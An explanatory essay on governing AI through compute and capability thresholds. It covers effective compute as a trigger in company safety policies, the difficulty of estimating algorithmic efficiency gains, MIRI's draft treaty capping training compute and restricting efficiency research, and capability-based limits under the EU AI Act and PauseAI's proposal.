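Better algorithms can partly make up for slower chips. In *Can China Build Advanced AI Without Advanced Chips?*, Hampton (2025) describes the Chinese company 01.AI, which said it had trained its Yi-Lightning model for $3 million, compared with an estimated $80 million to $100 million for GPT-4. The company needed only a couple of thousand chips. Yi-Lightning tied for seventh place with the original GPT-4o on a ranking based on users' preferences, though Hampton warns against relying on a single ranking.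 He also describes a Chinese laboratory that was developing video generation at about the same time as OpenAI but was limited to clips a few seconds long because it lacked computing power.

Hampton cites an estimate that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level halved every eight to nine months between 2012 and 2023. The H20 has 15 per cent of the H100's speed, so at that rate a developer limited to H20s would need about two years of algorithmic progress to match a model its rival had trained on the same number of H100s in the same time. If the methods spread, the rival would have the same algorithms and would still have faster chips. The thresholds can therefore keep China behind for some time, provided that BIS closes the gaps and the chips on sale outside China continue to improve, but they can only delay the point at which China reaches some dangerous level of ability.

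## Effective compute as a trigger in company safety policies

Unlike limits on chips, limits on effective compute account for better algorithms. Governments have so far preferred to count plain FLOP, but three leading AI companies wrote effective compute into their safety policies in 2023 and 2024. They used it to decide when a model had improved enough to need new tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon.

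### Twofold, fourfold and sixfold

Anthropic (2023) promised to run such tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. It would also test every three months, to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools. If a test gave a warning and stronger safeguards weren't ready, the company would pause training. It proposed to estimate effective compute from a model's performance, such as its cross-entropy loss on a test set.

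The multiple mattered because a model keeps improving between tests. Anthropic aimed to design tests that gave a warning at about one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would reach the level that worried it. Suppose an ability becomes dangerous at 60 units and the tests give a warning from 10 units. A model tested at 9 units passes. The next test, after a fourfold increase, comes at 36 units and gives a warning before the model reaches 60. If the company had tested only after each eightfold increase, the model could have gone from 9 units to 72 without a test.

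This worked only if the company knew how far the warning was from the danger. In an October 2024 review of the policy's first year, still published by Anthropic (2026), the company admitted that its tests in one domain were not designed to establish the sixfold margin. It couldn't make predictions of that kind confidently with its techniques, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. It had also finished its latest round of tests three days late. The second version of the policy, published at the same time, dropped the sixfold margin and lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, because the shorter interval had favoured frequent tests over thorough ones.

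The fourfold rule remained in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which required full testing if a model had at least four times the effective compute of the last fully tested model, or if six months' worth of post-training improvements had accumulated. Otherwise the model needed no more tests unless the executive in charge of the policy asked for them. The policy also set something closer to a hard cap on effective compute. If a model needed stricter protection against theft than Anthropic could yet provide, the company would not train another with equal or greater effective compute until it could provide that protection.

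OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* followed Anthropic's first policy within a few months and set a shorter interval between tests. OpenAI would test its frontier models "at every 2x effective compute increase during training runs", according to a passage quoted in thezvi's *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*. A summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, explains that the company would fine-tune the model to bring out dangerous abilities, then test it with and without safeguards. Google DeepMind's first framework, in May 2024, aimed for tests at every sixfold increase in effective compute.

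Anthropic estimated that compute for frontier models grew 4.2 times a year and that better pretraining algorithms added a gain of 2.8 times a year, which together come to about 12 times a year. At that rate, effective compute doubles in about three and a half months, quadruples in under seven and grows sixfold in nearly nine, which gives an idea of how often these rules would apply. But companies don't train models at a steady pace, and a run 16 times larger than the last would trigger Anthropic's original rule twice and OpenAI's four times.

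### What the companies use now

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. The version that took effect that July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has no fourfold trigger. The company now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model it judges "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed, or when it finds that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. The August 2026 report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), sets out claims about how likely the company's models are to cause harm on their own and what would limit that harm.

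The company justified the rewrite mainly by competition, arguing that the world might be less safe if one developer paused while others went ahead with weaker safeguards. It also said it could not specify far in advance which tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold, and that fixed lists of safeguards for future models had proved too rigid. It gave no specific reason in the policy for dropping the fourfold rule. That may be because the general reasons covered it, since the company had already warned in 2025 that effective compute was "fairly new" and that it might switch to another metric.

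In April 2025, OpenAI changed its approach with a new version of its *Preparedness Framework*, which relies on capability thresholds. The framework explains that until then the company had been confident its models were safe to release because of their limitations, and that stronger models would need more planning. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes "scalable evaluations", which are tests that OpenAI can repeat often, along with reports on whether a model has crossed a threshold. The first models released under the new version were o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI concluded that neither reached the "High" threshold in any of three risk categories. The company later wrote a separate document for the EU's AI Act, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which notes that OpenAI's own framework "does not depend on specific legal compute thresholds".

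Google DeepMind also dropped its effective compute multiple when it revised its policy in February 2025. It promised instead to test its strongest models regularly and to set alert levels below the abilities that concerned it.

All three companies have therefore replaced a numerical trigger with a judgement about what a model can do. This probably suits them, since a judgement gives them more discretion. But a rule based on effective compute was also becoming harder to apply sensibly, because it covered pretraining best, while a growing share of the companies' progress came from post-training. Anthropic had no way to convert post-training gains into effective compute, so it measured them in months.

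### Estimating the multiplier

To work out a run's effective compute, a developer needs a record of how well an old method did at several levels of compute. Suppose the record gives these prediction errors:

| Training compute | Prediction error with the old method |
|---|---|
| 1 × 10^24 FLOP | 2.10 |
| 2 × 10^24 FLOP | 2.05 |
| 4 × 10^24 FLOP | 2.00 |
| 8 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.95 |

A new method reaches 1.95 with 2 × 10^24 FLOP. The old method needed 8 × 10^24, so the multiplier is 4 and the run counts as 8 × 10^24 FLOP of effective compute.

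The multiplier is very sensitive to the error. If the new method had reached an error of 2.00 instead of 1.95, a difference of 2.5 per cent, the multiplier would have been 2. Seismologists estimating the yields of Soviet nuclear tests faced the same problem, because a small change in magnitude meant a large change in yield.

The best models also perform beyond the table's range. If a new model reaches 1.75, estimating its effective compute requires extending the old method's line by another four doublings, to about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 16 times more than anyone used with the old method in this example. The line might flatten out before that point. The older the base year, the more the estimate depends on runs that nobody has done or will do.

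Researchers call this multiplier the compute-equivalent gain. According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025), Davidson and colleagues devised the measure in 2023 for post-training methods. The gain from such a method is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without it. Suppose a model trained with 10^25 FLOP scores 60 per cent on a coding test, and teaching it to use tools raises its score to 70 per cent. If similar models without tools reach 70 per cent only at about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the gain is about 5, even though teaching the model to use tools may have taken very little compute. On a test where tools do not help, the gain from the same method would be 1.

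Sanderson and colleagues applied the ratio to changes in the design and training of models, including the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. An older translation system needed 7.7 × 10^19 FLOP, while a transformer that did at least as well needed 3.3 × 10^18, a gain of more than 20-fold. A comparison of larger models gives a gain of about 50-fold. They also estimated a rough 11-fold gain for DeepSeek-V3, which took 2.8 million hours of chip time to train, over Meta's Llama 3.1, which took 30.8 million. But the two companies used different chips and data, and DeepSeek had made several improvements at once, so it isn't clear what this last figure measures.

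They then trained small language models at two sizes. Improvements that they expected to work at any size gave a combined multiplier of up to 3.5. Others made the small models worse and matched the baseline only as the models grew, which fits the theory that these methods help mainly in large runs. A regulator that can afford only small experiments would give such a method a multiplier below 1, but a developer could then use it in a huge run, where it might help a great deal.

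### How fast efficiency improves

Estimates of how much algorithmic efficiency improves in a single year differ widely. Ho and colleagues (2024) used more than 200 results on standard texts from 2012 to 2023 and found a gain of about 3 times a year, with a plausible range from a little under 2 to a little over 5. Anthropic's figure of 2.8 comes from this paper.

In December 2025, Epoch AI gave a central estimate of about 6× a year for gains in algorithmic efficiency, with a range from 1× (no progress) to 50×. The same month, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimated gains of 16× to 60× a year for catching up to an ability that someone else has already reached.

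These figures partly measure different things. Ho and colleagues looked only at prediction error, so they left out most of what post-training adds. Anthropic informally estimated that post-training adds another factor of 3 a year, which would raise the total only to about 8. A developer who is catching up also has advantages the leader didn't have. It knows the ability is possible, can read about some of the methods, and can train on the leader's outputs. The highest figures are therefore better evidence of how quickly others will follow than of how quickly the leader improves.

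A law would have to choose one. Take a cap of 10^26 FLOP of effective compute, measured by the methods of a base year. The physical compute that a developer may use is the cap divided by the gain in efficiency since then:

| Gain in efficiency per year | Physical compute allowed after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP | 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP |
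| 60 times | 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP | 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP |

The highest and lowest allowances differ by a factor of 20 after one year and 400 after two. If the allowance shrinks by a factor of 3 each year, a developer could still train a model above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP after two years. If it shrinks by a factor of 60 each year, the developer would by then have less than a tenth of the compute that OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020.

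If officials assumed 3 when the true figure was 60, a developer could comply in the first year and still train a model with 20 times the effective compute the cap was meant to allow. If they assumed 60 when the true figure was 3, the cap would limit every developer to a twentieth of the intended amount.

### Wider access and a higher frontier

A lower cost for the same result helps everyone who trains models, including the leaders. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) separates two effects. The access effect lets more developers afford a given level of performance, and the performance effect lets each developer reach a higher level with the same spending. The paper's measure, compute efficiency, also includes cheaper hardware, so it grows faster than algorithmic efficiency alone. *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the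 Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* (Heim and Pilz) reports that the cost of training a model to classify images from a standard collection with 93 per cent accuracy fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

Suppose a large developer can afford 10^26 FLOP and a small one 10^25, and that algorithms improve by a factor of 3 a year for both. The small developer reaches the large one's starting level of effective compute after about two years and a month, by which time the large developer has ten times more. If algorithms improve by a factor of 6 a year, the delay is about 15 months, and at a factor of 60 it is about 7 months. Heim and Pilz call this delay the critical period, and think governments should use it to prepare, for example by having the stronger models find and fix security flaws before weaker models can exploit them. They warn that this may not work in fields such as biotechnology,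 where attack may be much easier than defence.

Their model assumes that everyone has the same algorithms and that nobody's spending changes. In practice, the largest developers have increased their spending faster than others and keep some of their methods secret, which would lengthen the delay. Publishing a model's weights would end the delay at once. Some dangerous models, such as specialised ones that predict how viruses interact with their hosts, may never need much compute.

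A cap on effective compute would act mainly on the performance effect. The leaders' physical compute allowance would shrink as their algorithms improved, so they would stay at the same level, but the access effect would continue. If algorithms improve by 6 times a year, a run that takes 10^26 FLOP in the base year takes 2.8 × 10^24 two years later, and many more organisations can afford it. They could all reach the cap, and any that wanted to could exceed it. Inspectors would have to watch smaller runs each year. This is the main reason some people would also restrict efficiency research.

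### Could a law use it?

Effective compute worked tolerably as a trigger for tests inside a company. The developer had its own data and could change the definition when it stopped making sense, and most mistakes led only to a few extra tests or a late one. Mistakes matter much more under a hard cap. A company told to stop at 10^26 will dispute the multiplier, and no existing method could settle the dispute.

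Lawmakers could define effective compute precisely, as the members of the MTCR did for missile range. They could name a set of test texts, publish the base year's curve and require every developer to read its effective compute off that curve. Two inspectors would then get the same answer. But that answer would depend entirely on the model's prediction error, so the law would in effect limit prediction error and then convert it into FLOP. The conversion would only add a doubtful extrapolation from an old curve. Anyone who trusts prediction error that much might as well limit it directly, which is roughly what OpenAI has proposed.

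A cap on ordinary compute that falls on a fixed schedule, perhaps to a third of its previous level each year, seems more workable. Inspectors could check compliance by counting chip-hours, and developers would know the cap years ahead. The schedule would certainly be wrong by some amount. If algorithms improved 6-fold a year, the effective compute of the most capable legal model would double each year, and governments would need test results to correct the schedule at each review. But the error would be public and the same for every developer, whereas with individual multipliers each developer would argue for its own.

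To estimate an individual multiplier properly, an agency would also need data that only the developers have. This includes the results of many training runs with old and new methods, at several sizes, and details of the training data. Sanderson and colleagues used rough estimates partly because companies seldom publish this information. It is among the most valuable information an AI company owns, and companies are guarding it more closely. Late in 2026, Anthropic planned to move more of its research into highly restricted computing clusters to protect its algorithmic secrets, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

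The developer would also have a reason to report a low figure. A company whose methods had improved sixfold could claim threefold and use twice as much physical compute before reaching the trigger. It could do this without lying by choosing a test on which its new methods helped little. Outsiders could estimate the progress of published methods from open models, but not that of secret ones.

Mathur reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's. They could examine the experiments themselves, which would make a false multiplier much harder to defend. The annual outside review in Anthropic's own policy, however, covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a reviewer could confirm that the company had followed its process without checking its estimates.

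## A compute cap joined to a ban on efficiency research

A cap on ordinary training compute is easier to enforce than one on effective compute, but it allows more capable models every year as training methods improve. Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have drafted a treaty that would also restrict research that improves those methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives the full text with a commentary on each article, as an example for governments to negotiate over. A conference version (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) followed in July.

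The treaty is meant to prevent artificial superintelligence, AI far smarter than people at every mental task, until somebody can build it safely. Its drafters think that could take decades and that building it with present methods would probably kill everyone. The United States and China would lead the treaty and press other countries to join. Under the draft, anyone who develops AI beyond the treaty's limits without permission counts as trying to build superintelligence, so nobody would have to prove what a developer intended.

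### The thresholds

| Compute used in a training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval |
| From 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Report, approval and monitoring, with approved techniques only |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden |
| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP | Forbidden |

Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they limited compute instead. They set the ban at a level where they expect models trained with 2025 methods not to be dangerous, with some margin for better methods. That level is low compared with existing training runs. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above 10^24. GPT-3 would fall in the monitored band.

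The limit on post-training deals with those existing models. Many developers have published their models' weights, and nobody can recall them. The draft therefore counts any further training of a model that predates the treaty as post-training and caps it at 10^23 FLOP per run. The definitions don't specify whether compute from successive runs on the same model is added together.

To enforce the thresholds, governments would move every group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s into declared facilities open to inspectors. MIRI's *Summary* compares a group of that size to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. At MIRI's assumed speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so a developer could hardly use unmonitored chips to break the main ban. But the same chips would reach the post-training limit of 10^23 in about ten weeks,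 so that limit would be much easier to break in secret.

A developer who wants to train in the monitored band must first hand over the training code, the data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing. They also check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list. During the run, officials can ask for copies of the model and order a pause if the model's abilities worry them. They can also make exceptions, even above 10^24 FLOP, for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine.

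### How the thresholds would fall

The proposal assumes that methods will still improve somewhat despite the ban. A Coalition Technical Body, a permanent staff of inspectors and specialists under a Director-General, would have to detect these improvements. It could test any model trained in the monitored band for dangerous abilities and for new ways of prompting that get more out of an old model. If it found that a model trained with 3 × 10^23 FLOP could do what had taken 10^24 when the treaty began, it could lower the ban's threshold to 3 × 10^23 and reduce the size of cluster that may go unmonitored.

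The body would have the code, data and compute for each of these models, which an agency estimating effective compute from outside would not have. But models in the monitored band contain only approved techniques, so testing them would show little about what a banned or secret technique could do.

The United States and China would initially make up an Executive Council, and either could veto a change to the thresholds. If waiting would be dangerous, the Director-General could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both governments approved it. Scher and colleagues argue that the need for consensus protects the treaty from short-term pressure to relax it. The veto does make it harder to raise a threshold, but as methods improve, the same amount of compute produces more capable AI, so either government could also relax the limit by vetoing a reduction.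 Japan similarly ended the 14-inch gun limit by withholding its agreement.

Lowering the thresholds would also work for only a few years. The authors use an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, which is near the low end of those in the last section. If that continued and the technical body lowered its limits to match, they would change as follows:

| Years after the start | Ban on training above | Largest unmonitored cluster, in H100s |
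|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 FLOP | 16 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP | 5.3 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP | 1.8 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP | 0.6 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP | 0.2 |

MIRI puts an H100 at 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer hardware, so by the fourth year inspectors would have to monitor home computers. MIRI doubts that anyone could do this and thinks it would be wrong to try. For the treaty to last for decades, it has to slow improvements in algorithmic efficiency.

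### What the research article restricts

The authors want to restrict research because of possible sudden jumps as well as average progress. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years of ordinary progress, and another jump like that might come with little warning. Someone might also find an entirely different way to build AI that needs few chips, which would make limits on compute useless.

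Article VIII restricts improvements to general-purpose AI training that would "significantly" raise the AI's abilities towards superintelligence or "dramatically" cut the compute it needs. According to the commentary, this covers pretraining, post-training and inference. The article also restricts the design of faster or more efficient AI chips and advances in making them, partly because a data centre with efficient chips uses less electricity and is easier to hide.

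Another restriction covers distributed training, in which many separate groups of chips train one model over long-distance connections. Sixty groups of 16 H100s could do 10^24 FLOP in about twelve days if they lost no time on communication, and each group would look too small to need monitoring. The draft treats chips that work together as a single cluster, so such a run would be illegal, but inspectors might not notice it.

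The technical body could restrict research into approaches other than machine learning, such as simulated evolution or programs modelled on the wiring of the brain, if that research seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. The website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a broader version of the article. This version, Article VIII, restricts all research into AI paradigms beyond machine learning, as well as any improvement to the methods behind frontier models that would make AI more capable, or more efficient to develop or use.

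A division of the technical body would classify restricted research as either controlled or prohibited. Governments would have to monitor controlled research and open it to review. Nobody could fund, host, supervise, teach or publish prohibited research. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks, would remain legal if it didn't advance general abilities.

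The article limits the work that leads to new techniques, and the approved list keeps new techniques out of monitored runs. The article sets no limit on efficiency itself, so developers could use every approved technique as efficiently as they liked. A numerical limit would need an agreed measure of efficiency, which does not exist. It would also apply only after someone had found the better method, and governments cannot make people forget a method once it has spread.

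### How inspectors would police research

Each country would set up an agency to keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, punish violations and provide a secure way to report accidental discoveries. American and Chinese officials would interview people who had worked on restricted topics, and might track where they worked. They could also place auditors in high-risk organisations, including former AI laboratories. Anyone who reported a violation would have a right to protection, including asylum. If there was credible evidence of a secret project, the Executive Council could order an inspection, and the country concerned would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours.

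The plan depends on there being few people to watch. Scher and colleagues count 2,708 contributors in the lists six companies give for their models, and estimate about 5,000 across all the leading companies. They think a few hundred of these are critical to frontier development. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and Scher and colleagues estimate that millions or tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI.

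The draft relies on nuclear precedents for much of this. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is secret in the United States from the moment anyone produces it, even in private. Another precedent is the International Science and Technology Center, which from 1994 kept former Soviet weapons scientists employed on peaceful work. The draft also cites American controls on cryptography, which seem closer to AI research because cryptography is mostly mathematics and software. The United States relaxed those controls in 1996.

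### Would a compute cap slow research without a ban?

A compute cap might by itself slow the search for better methods if that research needed a great deal of compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) tested whether it does. Peter Barnett published the study before the draft, which he wrote with three others. He listed 36 improvements to pretraining that went into Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models whose developers had described their methods in detail. For each improvement, he added up the compute used to train every model in the experiments of the paper that introduced it, and worked out how fast the researchers' hardware was.

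Many of the improvements had needed very little compute. The transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips, which is 1/250 of the draft treaty's monitoring threshold. At the speed its drafters assume, 16 H100s could do that in about 42 minutes. Nine of the 36 improvements took a negligible amount of compute because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation, so researchers could check the result without training a whole model. Some of them needed many chips, but only briefly. ZeRO, a way of spreading a model's training over many processors, used hardware as fast as about 50 H100s for short tests.

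Barnett then asked how many of the improvements researchers could have developed under a strict cap. About half could have been developed with no more compute than was used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. About half could also have been developed with eight H100s, which is half the number the treaty would leave unmonitored. He concluded that compute caps alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

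The estimates could be too low or too high. Researchers used more compute than the study counts, because published papers leave out failed experiments and developers often don't trust a method until it has been tested again in a much larger model. But researchers had little reason to save compute, and under a cap they would probably run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones earlier. The study covers only open models and leaves out post-training.

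The compute used in experiments was also growing, about 2.5-fold a year among the improvements that needed a meaningful amount. If that continued, the median would reach 10^24 FLOP by 2028, and Barnett thinks a cap at that level might then slow progress. The draft treaty's ban is also set at 10^24 FLOP, but it applies to each run, while Barnett's figure is the total for a paper's experiments. The ban would therefore obstruct research less than a cap on that total would.

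A count of improvements treats them all as equally useful, which they aren't. Sanderson and colleagues distinguish compute-independent advances, which help about equally at any scale, from compute-dependent ones, which bring most of their benefit in large runs. The table gives the compute-equivalent gains that they estimated from earlier papers and, for some methods, those from their own experiments, in models with about 50 million and 110 million weights. A gain below 1 means that a method needs more compute:

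| Method | Class | Estimated gain | Gain in the smaller model | Gain in the larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Dependent | 20 to 50 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Mixture of experts (uses only some of the weights for each token) | Dependent | 7 to 11 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Sparse attention (compares each token with only some earlier ones) | Dependent | 4.8 to 7 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
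| Rotary embeddings (a way to encode word order) | Independent | 1.7 | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalisation (rescales the numbers inside the model) | Independent | 1.67 | 1.84 | 1.42 |

The largest estimated gains come from compute-dependent methods, so a cap on large runs would withhold more of the benefit than a simple count of methods suggests. The experiments support this only weakly. Even in the larger model, sparse attention didn't quite match the baseline, and both models were tiny by current standards. The combined gain from compute-independent methods also fell, from about 3.5 in the smaller model to 1.8 in the larger one.

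The classes sort methods by the scale of compute at which they help, but researchers may discover a method at a different scale. Sanderson and colleagues classify the transformer as compute-dependent, yet its inventors needed only eight chips. Under a cap without a research ban, researchers could keep finding such methods in small experiments, and anyone who later broke the cap could use them all at once. I think this is the best argument for adding a research ban to a cap on compute.

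### Objections and the authors' replies

Scher and colleagues call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea" and answer several objections to it themselves.

Restricted research is hard to define. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer tested it on translation. Article VIII permits work on specific applications, so an official in 2017 might well have approved the work. The draft would create a standing office to rule on borderline cases, advise researchers and move the boundary when necessary, much as an American agency decides every day what counts as a nuclear secret. The office would help more with familiar kinds of research than with surprising results. The draft's wording also leaves room for dispute, and SALT I showed how much trouble the word "significantly" can cause. The version on the book's website is less ambiguous, but it would restrict work that only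 made existing models cheaper to run.

The same method can also serve both harmless and dangerous purposes. Layer normalisation, for example, speeds up the training of a medical model as well as a general one. The restrictions are meant to be narrow, with negligible damage outside AI, but the proposal acknowledges that they may have to be "somewhat broad" within it.

Research is easy to hide, too, especially if it needs only a few people and ordinary computers. The authors concede this about work on alternatives to machine learning. They expect intelligence agencies to notice large projects, and think most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. A hidden discovery would also be hard to use in a declared run above 10^22 FLOP, because inspectors would read the code, but nobody would check smaller runs.

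The authors acknowledge that the treaty would deprive people of the benefits of better AI. They would let people keep using existing models, and they argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would justify the loss. The case for restricting research depends heavily on this argument, which will not persuade readers who think the danger is much smaller.

Bans on teaching and publishing also threaten free inquiry. American courts have never settled whether the nuclear secrecy rules violate the right to free speech. The government sued a magazine in 1979 to stop an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case. The authors accept that governments could abuse the power to track researchers and monitor computers, and suggest narrow legal powers and oversight by several countries. They mainly reply that the alternative is worse, because if a private company built superintelligence,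 one to ten people might control it. This argument holds only if superintelligence is likely to arrive soon without a treaty.

### Waiting to decide

Governments that wait until the danger is clearer could find themselves unable to restrain AI. In *The Closing Window*, published in August 2026, Barnett examines 15 developments that could leave them in that position. He rates five as almost impossible to reverse, including continued algorithmic progress and the arrival of new paradigms. He rates distributed training and the failure of research restrictions as difficult to reverse.

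He argues that governments would probably need some restrictions on research to hold AI back for more than a few months. Researchers could undermine these by moving to countries that refuse to cooperate. A government might also keep inspectors out of its classified laboratories, leaving its rivals unable to confirm that it had no secret programme. But so few people can advance the frontier that others might notice if a government recruited many of them.

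AI systems that could do the research themselves would make restrictions on human researchers far less effective. Inspectors would then have to watch how people used existing models, which is much harder than watching for large training runs. In August 2025 the treaty's drafters thought that existing models weren't obviously capable enough for this to matter, but that judgement needs constant revision.

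If distributed training improved, governments could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters, further reduce their permitted size, or ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. Barnett warns that a competent adversary might evade the traffic checks, and that a lower size limit would mean more intrusive monitoring.

Since nobody can identify the point at which restraint becomes impossible, he advises governments to prepare early. They should track AI chips, keep chip production in few places, develop ways to monitor chips, require companies to report what their models can do, and start talks between the United States and China. None of these measures would slow efficiency research, although he considers its progress almost impossible to reverse. They are meant to be easy enough for governments to adopt before deciding to restrain AI, and a research ban would not be. If governments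 waited two years and methods improved threefold each year, the treaty's thresholds would have to start at about one-ninth the level to prevent the same abilities.

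## Limits defined by test results

MIRI's treaty limits compute because nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training. Once a model exists, a regulator can test it instead. The result reflects everything the developer added after pretraining, as well as tools and long thinking time if the testers allow them. On most tests GPT-5 would rank above GPT-4.5, whereas a ranking by compute puts GPT-4.5 first. The regulator also doesn't need to estimate anyone's algorithmic efficiency, because two models with the same score are treated the same even if one took ten times as much compute to develop.

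This is a strong case for writing capability into the rule. Lawmakers would then have to decide which tests count, what score is too high, and what to do before there is a model to test. The European Union, the campaign group PauseAI and the researcher Eleanor Watson have approached these decisions differently.

### The EU's legal test

The AI Act places its stricter duties on "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the text as of July 2026, a model belongs to this class if suitable technical methods, including benchmarks, show that it has "high impact capabilities". The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is only presumed to have them.

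The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. The criteria it must consider, reproduced in Prighter's *Annex XIII*, include the number of weights, the quality or size of the training data, the compute (or the cost, time or energy of training), and the kinds of input and output the model handles. They also include benchmark results and the model's reach, including how many businesses and individuals in the EU use it. According to a European Commission Q&A page, a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. Most of these criteria are inputs or measures of popularity, and the annex gives no formula for combining them.

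The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a company to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that its model meets or will meet the test, which can be long before the model is finished. Under the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers should estimate their compute before the main pretraining run starts and report it to two significant figures.

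The developer can then try to rebut the presumption but bears the burden of proof. It must send the Commission what it knows about the model's abilities, including benchmark results or forecasts of them from smaller runs. The Commission also strongly advises it to describe the model's architecture, data, training methods, expected use of tools and anything else that affects its abilities. The developer's arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. Before rejecting them, the Commission must send the developer a draft decision and hear its reply. The stricter duties apply throughout this process and end only if the Commission accepts the arguments. The developer must notify the Commission again if the facts later change substantially.

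Safeguards don't help to rebut the presumption. In the Commission's view, a capable model with good safeguards still poses systemic risks, and the safeguards are a way of meeting the duties. The classification therefore depends on what the model can do.

Suppose two companies notify the Commission of models with forecast scores well below those of the leading models. One model was trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and the other with 3 × 10^26 FLOP. The first company has a reasonable case, but the second will find it much harder to make one, because the Commission considers how far the compute exceeds the threshold, and a developer would seldom spend that much on a mediocre model.

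The guidelines don't set a fixed level for high-impact capabilities, and the Commission expects the level to rise as the best models improve. A model can therefore fall outside the class because its rivals have improved, even if it is as dangerous as before. This may be acceptable for a trigger meant to direct attention to the frontier. It could not work as a hard cap, because the most advanced model would always meet the threshold, however capable it was.

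In practice, the Commission currently relies mostly on compute to identify models in the class. A model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP that matched the best models would legally belong to the class, but the Commission interprets the law as currently requiring developers to notify it only when a model meets a compute threshold. There is one threshold for new models and another for modified ones. The Commission would have to find any other model in the class itself.

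Under Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, benchmarks should supplement the compute threshold, and both should be strong predictors of a model's capabilities and risks. The European Commission can add benchmarks by the same procedure it would use to change the threshold. Its Joint Research Centre has gathered outside experts to advise on classification and published outside studies, including Vanschoren's *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (2025). An industry lobbying submission on the draft guidelines, *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, asked for a capability-based alternative to the threshold, but argued that relying fully on benchmarks would create legal uncertainty because they saturate and go out of use so quickly. In July 2026 Article 51 still contained the original compute figure and no benchmark.

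### PauseAI's line at 86 per cent

PauseAI wants a treaty that allows the training of powerful general models only if somebody can guarantee their safety. Nobody can do that at present, so the treaty's thresholds would work as hard caps. The October 2024 version (PauseAI, 2024) covered any model that met at least one of three criteria: more than 10^12 weights, more than 10^25 FLOP of training compute, or capabilities that "are expected to exceed GPT-4".

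PauseAI (2025) replaced the comparison to GPT-4 with a limit based on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from law to physics. The limit applies to models expected to score above 86 per cent. OpenAI had reported a score of 86.4 per cent for GPT-4, so the new limit was almost the same as the old one, but anybody with the questions could now check whether a model exceeded it.

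A fixed score has an advantage over the EU's moving standard, because a model over the limit doesn't become legal when a competitor releases a better one. Unlike a compute cap, a fixed score also doesn't loosen as training methods improve.

PauseAI is worried about AI that escapes human control, but its limit uses MMLU, which tests the kind of knowledge that examiners ask students about. A small model drilled on exam questions would exceed the limit, while a model that was excellent at breaking into computers but poor at history might not. The EU lets developers argue that their model is an exception, but PauseAI's text has no procedure for this.

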